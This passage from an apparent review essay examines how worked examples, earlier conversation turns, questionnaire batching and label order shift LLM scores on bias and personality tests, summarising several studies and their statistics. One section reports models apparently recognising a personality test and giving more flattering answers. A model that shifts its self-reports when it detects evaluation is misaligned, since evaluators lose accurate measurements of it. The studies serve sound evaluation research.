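where γ is the error that earns half marks. A copied answer that is off by ten times γ scores about 0.01, so copying can't raise a model's score by accident. It can still lower the score of a model that would otherwise have analysed the data correctly. Wong and colleagues did their preliminary tests partly on older models, so copying may be less common in the newest models they evaluated, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

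### Newer models need examples less

The case for examples weakens if models understand the task without them. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared few-shot and zero-shot prompts on mathematics problems. Their few-shot prompts contained step-by-step solutions, while their zero-shot prompts asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral families, along with some older models.

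The researchers first found a scoring error in widely used evaluation software. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, the software took the last number in a reply as the answer, even if the model had put a different number in the box. This made zero-shot performance look worse than it was. After they corrected the error, zero-shot prompts outperformed the standard eight-example prompt.

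Much of the apparent benefit of examples had come from showing models how to end a reply so that the scoring software could read it. In another test using the original scoring, the researchers replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is". The examples still helped somewhat. When the researchers replaced that phrase too, accuracy fell back to about the zero-shot level.

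With the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues tried several methods for choosing examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. For the stronger models, eight examples usually did no better than none. Examples with solutions written by more capable models worked better than traditional examples and sometimes beat zero-shot prompts. Weaker or older models, including LLaMA3.2-1B and LLaMA2-7B, improved substantially with traditional examples. Whether examples are needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

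The researchers concluded that strong models mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little damage to the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy, which supports this view. But their comparison of individual errors complicates it. For LLaMA3.1-8B on GSM8K, the results were:

| | Right with 8 examples | Wrong with 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 1,045 | 91 |
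| Wrong without examples | 92 | 91 |

Adding examples can change which questions a model gets right even when its average accuracy barely changes. Accuracy was 86.1% without examples and 86.2% with them, but the examples changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, or about 14% of the set. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. The content of the examples may not explain them either, since almost any change to a prompt can alter the steps of a long calculation.

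These findings are weaker evidence about unclear questions. A word problem about trees in a grove leaves little doubt about what the asker wants, and the zero-shot prompt included instructions on how to reason and where to put the answer. The results mainly suggest that an instruction can replace examples when the task is familiar. An instruction was enough to get "True" or "False" replies in the toxicity experiment by Desai and colleagues, but instructions alone were not enough in the experiment with wugs and daxes.

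Developers have given similar advice about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, says these models need different prompts from the company's GPT models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's advice to try a zero-shot prompt first and add examples if needed, because reasoning models often produce good results without them. OpenAI meant this advice to help users get good output, and has since released several newer generations of models.

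### Why the argument is weaker for tendencies

All the direct evidence for using examples comes from tasks with correct answers, and the studies' safeguards depend on knowing those answers. Misra and colleagues could detect the position rule because it produced errors on half the questions, and Wong and colleagues could give copied numbers a score close to zero. If a model chooses the certain payment after four examples that show the same choice, researchers can't detect copying this way because the question has no correct answer.

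Elicitation has the same limitation. When measuring a capability, an evaluator can improve a prompt until accuracy stops rising, then check the result on new questions. A preference for safe payments has no best score to aim for, so a researcher who adjusts the examples until the answers "make sense" may be choosing the examples that produce the expected tendency. New questions would reproduce the same bias. NAAIMES's guidance excludes propensity evaluations, so its advice on prompting for capability doesn't settle how to measure what a model does by default.

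A model can misread a zero-shot prompt, which weakens the measurement of its tendencies. Practice trials can teach human participants how to respond, such as which button selects a gamble, without teaching them what to prefer. But a worked example about gambles teaches a model both the response format and a preference, because its label has to be one of the choices. Clearer instructions avoid this problem, and a researcher can check comprehension with a question that has only one sensible answer, such as a choice between a certain $10 and a certain $5.

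## The case that a tendency exists only relative to a context

A model that passes a comprehension check still answers in some context, and might answer differently in another. According to the third position, the 53% and 75% in the invented risk case are both correct, the first for a bare question and the second for a question after four examples.

Write c for everything that comes before the question, and b(c) for the strength of a bias in that context. A zero-shot test measures b at a single point. Users meet something closer to an average,

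b(in use) = Σ_c w(c) · b(c),

where w(c) is the share of conversations in which context c comes before the question. The zero-shot result estimates this average well only if b hardly varies or the variations happen to cancel. The weights also differ between a tutoring app and a medical service, so one model can have several averages.

On this view, a model can still have lasting tendencies. Its weights fix the whole function b, which is as much a property of the model as a single number would be. Similarly, it is a property of salt that it dissolves in water but not in oil.

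### Why no prompt is neutral

Deployed models nearly always answer after earlier text, such as a system prompt, a user's previous messages or their own replies. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls a personality test that removes all of this text a "Disney World test" because its setting is artificial.

Removing text from a prompt doesn't eliminate the prompt's influence the way purifying a chemical sample removes other substances. If a model infers its task from whatever it reads, a multiple-choice question on its own is still evidence about the task, and it probably looks more like an exam than like someone asking for advice.

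Adding harmless text doesn't produce a neutral prompt either, because the text has to be about something. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and answered a questionnaire about their symptoms. Over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, the symptom scores rose in four of the five models.

### Eight models after a biased message

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) is the most direct test of the third position. Its scenarios come from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which contains 30,000 tests about management decisions and was built for zero-shot use.

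Each test has a control version and a treatment version. In one, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. That number has no bearing on the decision, so a model that moves towards it shows anchoring. The score is

m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|),

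where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the control and treatment versions, y₁ and y₂ are reference points, and k is +1 or −1 depending on which direction counts as biased. Suppose both reference points are 90% and k is +1. A model that chooses 40% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version has moved from 50 points away to 20 points away, so m = (50 − 20)/50 = 0.6. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the model moved against the bias.

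Weerasekara and colleagues chose nine biases: anchoring, availability, the bandwagon effect, confirmation bias, framing, in-group bias, loss aversion, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long or costly a project will be) and status quo bias. They used a language model to write messages in which a user expresses one of these biases. They paired each bias expressed in a message with each bias tested by a scenario, using 300 messages per pair, for a total of 24,300. A jury of three models checked that each message sounded natural and expressed the intended bias.

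Eight models answered the scenarios under three conditions: with no earlier turn, after a neutral user turn, and after a biased one. With m_∅, m_n and m_b for the three scores, the effects are

presence = |m_n| − |m_∅|

content = |m_b| − |m_n|

total = |m_b| − |m_∅| = presence + content.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute score was 0.350 with no earlier turn, 0.436 after a neutral turn and 0.401 after a biased turn. Adding a neutral turn therefore raised the score by 0.086 (the presence effect), and replacing it with a biased turn lowered the score by 0.035 (the content effect), for a total increase of 0.051. A study without the neutral condition would have found only the total increase, and might well have attributed it to the user's bias.

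The results for all eight models were as follows (small mismatches come from rounding):

| Model | Total | Presence | Content | No earlier turn | Neutral turn | Biased turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.051 | +0.086 | −0.035 | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.022 | +0.061 | −0.039 | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.064 | −0.101 | +0.037 | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
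| GPT-4o | 0.000 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.009 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | +0.040 | +0.046 | −0.007 | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | +0.033 | +0.052 | −0.018 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.030 | +0.058 | −0.028 | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

The total effect was positive in six models. In GPT-4o, the two parts of the effect cancelled out, so comparing only the first and third conditions would have suggested that context made no difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model with a negative total effect. A neutral turn lowered its score by 0.101, and a biased turn raised it by about a third of that amount.

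A biased user message did not generally make a model show that same bias. Llama-3.1-8B's content effect was −0.020 when the message expressed the bias that the scenario tested and −0.026 when it expressed a different one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). The effect was no stronger for matching biases in the other seven models either.

The planning fallacy may be an exception. In a separate analysis, Weerasekara and colleagues compared each matching pair with a weighted mix of the eight pairs that had the same scenario bias but a different message bias. Planning-fallacy messages stood out in seven of the eight models. The reported p-value of zero means that none of the eight comparison pairs had a larger gap, but any given pair out of nine would have the largest gap by chance about 11% of the time. The similar results across models are better evidence than any single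 p-value, although all the models received the same messages.

### How far the study supports the third position

The "presence" effect covers more than the presence of a user turn. In the main text's procedure, the model receives the opening of the scenario and the user's message, writes a short reply, and then receives the rest of the scenario and the question. With no earlier turn, it receives the whole scenario and the question at once. The neutral condition therefore adds a user message and the model's own reply, and splits the scenario in two. Any of these changes could have affected the score.

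The content effect is less confounded because the neutral and biased conditions share this structure, but the model's intermediate reply can still differ between them. If that reply contains an objection to a biased message, the objection is in the context when the model makes its decision, which might explain why biased messages often lowered the score.

The paper's appendices describe a different experiment, in which the conditions differ only in the user's message, the model chooses among three options, and the score is 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions, so it's unclear which procedure produced the results.

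Averaging absolute scores can also make erratic answers look like bias. If a model scores +0.4 on one scenario and −0.4 on another, it has no consistent bias, yet its average absolute score is 0.4. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked answers at random. Its signed scores averaged close to zero, but its absolute scores averaged 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 real models they tested (0.32 to 0.41). Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 0.350 to 0.436 could therefore mean that its answers became more biased or more erratic. The scoring in the appendices doesn't settle which, since random guessing between options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 also averages 0.5.

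Absolute values can be misleading, as with status quo bias. Malberg and colleagues found strongly negative scores for it on average, because the models tended to prefer change. If a model came to favour change even more, its absolute score would rise, and it would count as having more status quo bias. Weerasekara and colleagues used absolute values so that changes of sign wouldn't distort the differences, but readers also need the signed averages to know the direction of the models' biases.

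Their explanations by training method are conjecture. They attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's results to Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, and DeepSeek-V3's positive content effect to training on step-by-step reasoning. Each explanation rests on one model, which differs from the others in many ways besides training method, and DeepSeek-V3's effect of 0.009 was not statistically significant.

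All eight models date from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. There is more recent evidence, from a different experiment, that context still matters. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how far a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation, such as refusing a request, carries over into later turns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed patterns largely consistent with those of open models, and the carry-over disappeared when the conversation was incoherent.

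*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured the personality scores of models playing assigned characters, before and after a life event. GPT-5.5's scores changed by 0.064 on average when it only repeated the test, and by 0.100 when the character had experienced an event and reflected on it. For the older and smaller Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were 0.025 and 0.228. Playing a character well may require such changes, so they are weaker evidence about a model's own tendencies.

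The conditional-bias study gives good reason to doubt that a zero-shot score stays the same in a conversation, but it is much weaker evidence that conversation makes models more biased. One model's score moved in the opposite direction from the other seven, so researchers can't correct zero-shot scores by adding a constant.

### Earlier questions in the same session

A questionnaire can create its own context, even if the researcher supplies no worked examples. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of one to 20 questions, starting a new session for each batch.

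As the batches grew, the models described themselves in more flattering terms. When the batch size rose from one to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, while its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. When the batch size rose from one to ten, the change was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

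Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognised a personality test and adjusted their answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five random questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once, so the length of the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain it all either, because about half the effect, 0.54 standard deviations, remained when the researchers reversed the wording of every item.

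More recent models have the knowledge this explanation requires. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the social desirability of 100 personality statements, and their average ratings were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.993). That doesn't show that they tilt their own answers in the same way.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the comparison to questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public", seeing the questions either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the questions together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its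 alcohol score rose from 2.5 to 5.2, which suggests that the effect depends on the topic as well as the model.

O'Malley acknowledges that this design can't separate recognising a test from other effects of a longer prompt. For instance, a model that sees one question on its own may pick an answer near the middle of the scale. The depression scores are also evidence against treating isolated questions as the purer measurement. The general population averages about 3, so the isolated questions produced a "random member of the public" with far more symptoms than usual. The comparison is rough because the prompt didn't specify an age or sex, but a gap this large is hard to explain by demographics alone.

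When a session also keeps the model's answers, a zero-shot prompt starts to resemble a few-shot prompt. Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models a 120-item personality test, presenting each item either alone or after all the earlier items and the model's replies. In the second condition, the prompt for the last item contained 119 answered questions, which work like in-context examples except that the model wrote the labels.

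The history made answers more consistent. When the response options were shown in three different orders, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer all three times to 12% of items presented alone and 59% of items presented with history. But the history also changed the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate, because a model can settle into a pattern early in the test and keep following it. Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling the items made little difference, but Sandhan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to question order.

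Some changes of context have little effect on a model's self-reports, though. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing assigned characters gave almost the same self-reports at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6. Observers' ratings of the conversations did change. For the most intense characters, these ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format, while self-reports moved by only 0.2. Asking a model about itself can thus miss a shift in how it behaves.

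### The model's own reasoning

The working that a reasoning model writes becomes part of the context for its answer. With r for the reasoning, the zero-shot probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

Even a measurement that uses one fixed prompt therefore averages over many contexts that the model itself writes. If context matters as much as the third position suggests, one might expect more reasoning to change a bias, and might hope that the bias would shrink.

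Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. He gave them to seven models from four families and asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. He collected ten replies for each combination, making 12,350 calls in total.

The token limits controlled the amount of reasoning poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average at the three higher limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to, and often exceeded the lowest positive limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

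He found no reliable fall in bias as reasoning increased. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than their non-reasoning counterparts on average, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Average scores were mostly between 0.24 and 0.30, so this interval makes a large reduction unlikely. Small effects remain possible, as do effects of much longer reasoning, which the study didn't test.

The content of a model's output may matter more than its length. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it. The average reduction was only 0.015, from a bias of about 0.16, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

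The paper's other main result needs checking. Kraishan reports that anchoring was the only bias in the human direction and that framing was reliably reversed. His score is

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers to the treatment and control versions and n is the number of options. This subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. The simplified score that Malberg and colleagues use for most of their tests does the opposite, and they found positive averages for framing (0.41) and loss aversion (0.33). If Kraishan kept their values of k, as his description suggests, his formula would reverse the sign of many results. He offers other explanations, including newer models and repeated sampling. The finding about reasoning rests on the size of the scores, so a reversed sign wouldn't affect it.

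### A shared baseline

Defenders of zero-shot tests can accept most of this argument and still keep their method. Reference tables give boiling points at a standard pressure, even though water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The standard pressure is a convention that lets chemists compare substances. In the same way, Malberg and colleagues could compare 20 models, and Knipper and colleagues 45, because every model in each study answered under the same conditions.

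A baseline also has to be repeatable, and some evidence suggests that zero-shot baselines are. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores were stable and reproducible under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the models in a particular location or event. The third position also needs a repeatable zero-shot baseline, since Weerasekara and colleagues define their presence and total effects as differences from the zero-shot score.

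A ranking of models from one context is only useful in another if the order stays roughly the same. In the conditional-bias study, the order partly held: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B had the three highest scores in all three conditions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had the fourth-highest score with no earlier turn and the lowest after either kind of earlier turn. Someone who used the zero-shot results to choose the least biased model for a chat service would have picked Gemma-2-9B instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

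Defenders of zero-shot prompts have a stronger point about who chooses the contexts. A developer who wants a model to look unbiased could search for a context that lowers its score and report only that one. A fixed zero-shot prompt prevents this, and so would a set of contexts that researchers agree on before testing. Choosing a representative set is harder, because the weights w(c) depend on how people use a service, and outside researchers rarely have the conversation logs. They can still report the zero-shot score beside scores from a few named contexts. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.378 with no earlier turn and 0.397 after a neutral one. Those two scores support a narrower claim than "GPT-4o is biased", but one that another laboratory can check.

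## How the labels and order of examples change answers

Worked examples might clarify which task the researcher means, teach the model a new task, or supply answers for it to copy. Changing the labels helps researchers tell which of these is happening. If examples only clarify the task, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the questions and format stay the same. If examples teach a rule, the answers should follow whatever rule connects the questions to the labels. If the model copies, its answers should depend on how often each label appears and where.

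### Three biases in GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), a study of GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, gave early evidence of copying. In one task, the model labelled a sentence from a film review "Positive" or "Negative". Reordering four examples in the prompt could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases.

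Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the examples. When there was only one example, the model often repeated that example's label. On a task with 14 topic labels, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last label had more influence than the majority label.

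Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that are frequent in its training text. On the topic task, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set had equal numbers of each. The more often a label appeared on the web, the more often GPT-3 tended to choose it (r = 0.67). This correlation came from prompts with no examples, so zero-shot prompts are still subject to this bias, though they avoid the first two.

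The biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities without removing its ability to classify text. On one review prompt, GPT-3 answered "Positive" too often, but it reached 94% accuracy when Zhao and colleagues required a probability of 68% for that answer instead of 50%. Contextual calibration, a control discussed later, builds on this idea.

### Why random labels did little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) seemed to show that labels hardly matter. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Most prompts had 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance dropped by only 0 to 5 points and usually stayed well above the zero-shot level.

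They then changed other parts of the examples to find out what was helping. Three changes did more damage:

- Replacing the example questions with sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.
- Removing the pairing of questions with labels left performance close to the zero-shot level or below it.

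Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the topic, the permitted answers and the format. The model already associates a glowing review with the word "positive", so the examples don't have to teach that connection. Others had called this "task location", since the examples help the model find a task it learned in training.

The result is compatible with majority-label bias, because random labels are usually mixed. With 16 examples and two equally likely labels, all 16 labels are the same in only 1 prompt in 32,768. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts in which one label dominates.

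It also describes averages over many datasets. On one set of financial sentences, random labels lowered the model GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. When every label was wrong, its score on classification tasks fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

This finding may not extend to measuring tendencies. Random labels did little harm to performance because the model could rely on a link it already knew between each question and its correct answer. A choice between $10 for certain and a gamble has no correct answer, so the labels may have more influence.

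### Eight examples with the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested prompts in which every example has the same label, a pattern that random labelling almost never produces. In the main task, a model was given a short description of an animal, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and completed it with "dog" or "cat". Liu put eight examples in the prompt, all labelled "cat", and tested the model on descriptions of dogs. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

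| Model | All eight labelled "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of zero means the models consistently preferred "cat". Reversing the test, with "dog" labels and descriptions of cats, gave nearly the same result. Three of the models also did tasks about sentiment, temperature and size. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed below 15% when the labels were all the same, which was 64 to 100 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. Doubling the number of examples to 16 didn't improve Pythia-1B's accuracy.

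Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell abruptly, from 42% with seven examples labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog" to 0% with all eight labelled "cat". Liu suggests that the model crosses a threshold at which it commits to one answer.

Position may explain part of this step. In a separate test, a single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the question, but had no effect when it came first. If the position of the "dog" example varied between runs, the 42% could be an average of runs with very different results.

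Liu recommends ending a prompt with one correct example whose label differs from the rest. But the test questions all described dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also score 100%. The added example may only have changed which label the model copied.

Current models may not behave the same way. This single-author study covered six base models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Two instruction-tuned models also showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the text without their usual chat template. With the template, the gap fell to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with matching labels than with balanced ones. Liu suspects that the template changes Qwen's outputs in ways that interact unpredictably with the labels.

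### What balanced examples added

Liu reports zero-shot accuracy of 90 to 100% for Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B, well above most of the balanced results in the table. The results may not be comparable, because Liu doesn't state whether the zero-shot figure covers only dogs or both animals, and a model that leans towards "cat" would score differently on dogs alone than on both. The gap therefore doesn't establish that even balanced examples lowered accuracy.

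A four-way version of the task, with the labels "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", allows a better comparison because it lists both conditions together. Balanced examples changed accuracy from 80% to 78% in Pythia-1B and from 95% to 78% in Llama-3.2-1B, but raised it from the 80s to 92% in Qwen3-8B. The probability that each model gave to the correct answer, "dog", changed far more:

| Labels in the examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
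|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| All "cat" | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" only | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |

Without examples, the models almost never continued the text with "dog", but they usually gave it a higher probability than the other three labels. Balanced examples made "dog" a likely continuation but didn't reliably improve the models' choice among the four labels. The examples mostly clarified the format, as Min and colleagues would predict.

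Examples can teach format and content separately. When Liu used the labels "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that a model began its answer with "very" rose from under 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 if every example was labelled "very positive", and 0.05 to 0.17 if every example was labelled "very negative". A researcher who adds examples only to fix the format may therefore change the content as well.

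### Nonsense labels and the Bayesian reading

Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. The main evidence comes from nonsense labels. When every example had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words a combined 42 to 67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%.

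The claim is too strong. With the mixed nonsense labels, 33 to 58% of the probability went to words outside the list. In the four-way task, "dog" also had a probability of at most 0.2% without any examples, so the nonsense labels may have failed to raise its probability rather than suppressed it. And when the examples showed only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still ranked "dog" first for 44% and 46% of the dog descriptions. Both models seem to have inferred that the answer should be an animal, even if the examples never named it.

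Liu also takes the nonsense result as evidence against the Bayesian account, in which a model infers the task from the examples. Liu accepts that eight matching labels are good evidence for the task "always give this answer", but argues that mixed nonsense labels fit no meaningful task, so a Bayesian learner should go back to sensible answers such as "dog".

But a Bayesian learner could also infer the task "answer with a word from this set". Training text contains many lists that pair items with arbitrary codes. Suppose each nonsense label is 1,000 times more likely under an arbitrary-code task than under "name the animal". After eight examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, towards arbitrary codes. Even a learner that began almost certain that the task was to name animals would then favour arbitrary codes. The result therefore rules out only a Bayesian learner that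 assigns probability only to meaningful tasks.

The effect of position is harder to reconcile with this account. A learner that treats the examples as independent evidence about one fixed task should give the same answer whatever their order, so moving a single "dog" example from first to last shouldn't take it from having no effect to having a complete effect. A Bayesian learner could weight recent examples more heavily if it expected the task to change partway through, but that requires an extra assumption.

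### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Liu used the logit lens, a method that treats an intermediate layer's output as if it were the last layer's, to see which answer scored highest at each layer.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, even when every example was labelled "cat". Accuracy fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu interprets this to mean that the middle layers encode the right answer and later layers override it.

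With balanced examples, accuracy also fell, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49%, so the later layers can override the answer even when the labels don't match. However, all the test descriptions were of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" whatever the description would also score 100%. Liu reports the reversed test for final answers but not for the layers.

To find the layers responsible, Liu used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. The steps were:

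1. Run Pythia-1B on a dog description after eight "cat" examples.
2. Run it on the same description after balanced examples, and save the output of its attention components.
3. Repeat the first run, replacing the attention output at layers 7, 10 and 11 with the saved version.

The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 that the model gave with balanced examples. Liu measures the recovery as

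recovery = (P_patched − P_same) / (P_balanced − P_same),

where P_same is the probability when all the labels match. These averages give 97%, and the paper's own estimate is 98.4%. All 560 possible sets of three layers recovered 18% on average, so the effect was concentrated in a few places. In Llama-3.2-1B it was more spread out, and the best three layers recovered only 42%.

Patching shows that these layers carry the influence of the labels to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model first worked out "dog" and then discarded it. Even if the model did, this wouldn't refute the Bayesian account, which describes how answers depend on prompts rather than what happens in each layer. A model could first work out the answer under each possible task and then weigh the tasks.

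"Encode, then override" may not be a general rule. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, also used the logit lens, on prompts with balanced labels. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the two labels stayed near zero through the intermediate layers and emerged only in the last few. This doesn't contradict Liu's results, because the prompts and models differ.

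### How attention could produce the biases

A more detailed account of majority-label and recency bias comes from Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, who studied Llama-7B and GPT-J. They focused on attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from earlier positions in the text. Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the position of each label gathers information about the example it belongs to.
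2. In the later layers, certain heads compare the new question with each example and give more weight to the similar ones.
3. Each label then contributes to the answer in proportion to its weight.

The output of a head is

o = Σ_p α_p · v_p,

where v_p is the information at position p and α_p is its weight. The weights sum to one. If the question is equally similar to four examples, and we ignore the rest of the text, each label has a weight of 1/4. With three labels "A" and one label "B", "A" gets 3/4 of the total. Majority-label bias then follows from simple addition. Recency bias follows if the model's information about word order increases the weights of later positions.

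Yu and Ananiadou tested both predictions with sentences labelled "foo" and "bar". Removing one "foo" example reduced attention to "foo" and increased attention to "bar". When they removed the information about position from 12 important heads, the variation in accuracy between orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Most of the variation remained, and the researchers suspect that earlier layers also contribute to it.

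In the main prompts of the same experiment, the last two examples always had the same label as the correct answer, so a model that copied the most recent label would have scored 100%. The average accuracy of 87.6% therefore doesn't show that examples can teach a new task, even though "foo" and "bar" mean nothing by themselves.

A cleaner test appears in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text. It measures two changes as the number of examples rises from zero to K:

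robustness = A_standard(K) − A_standard(0)

learning = A_remapped(K) − A_remapped(0).

A_standard is accuracy with the usual labels, and A_remapped is accuracy when the labels follow a new rule that the model can find only in the examples. In some models, A_standard fell as examples were added, in the worst cases to below chance. Learning a new rule and ignoring distracting examples are thus separate skills, and a test of one doesn't measure the other.

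### When balanced labels aren't enough

Using each label equally often in the examples doesn't always stop a model from favoring one label. Guo and Yuan tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on prompts with balanced labels. Two were conventional language models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. The test questions were balanced too, so an unbiased model would choose each label about half the time.

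With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled 91% of film reviews "positive". When Guo and Yuan changed only the label words, the model chose "strong" over "weak" 59% of the time and "quiet" over "loud" every time. Recency doesn't explain these results, because the last example in each case had the label the model chose less often. A model that always gives the same label scores 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone makes it look as if the model is guessing.

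In 33 of the 45 cases where a model gave one label nearly all the time, it already favoured that label with no examples. This resembles common-token bias, but frequency doesn't seem to be the cause, since the models favoured the more common word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed widely in frequency. Examples sometimes reversed the preference. The diffusion model iLLaDA favoured "safe" over "unsafe" with no examples, but chose "unsafe" in every condition with four or more examples.

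Unbalanced labels can also have a lopsided effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples shown to the judge. On one dataset, where human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers, the judge accepted:

- 86.0% after three "Yes" examples and one "No"
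- about 55% after two of each
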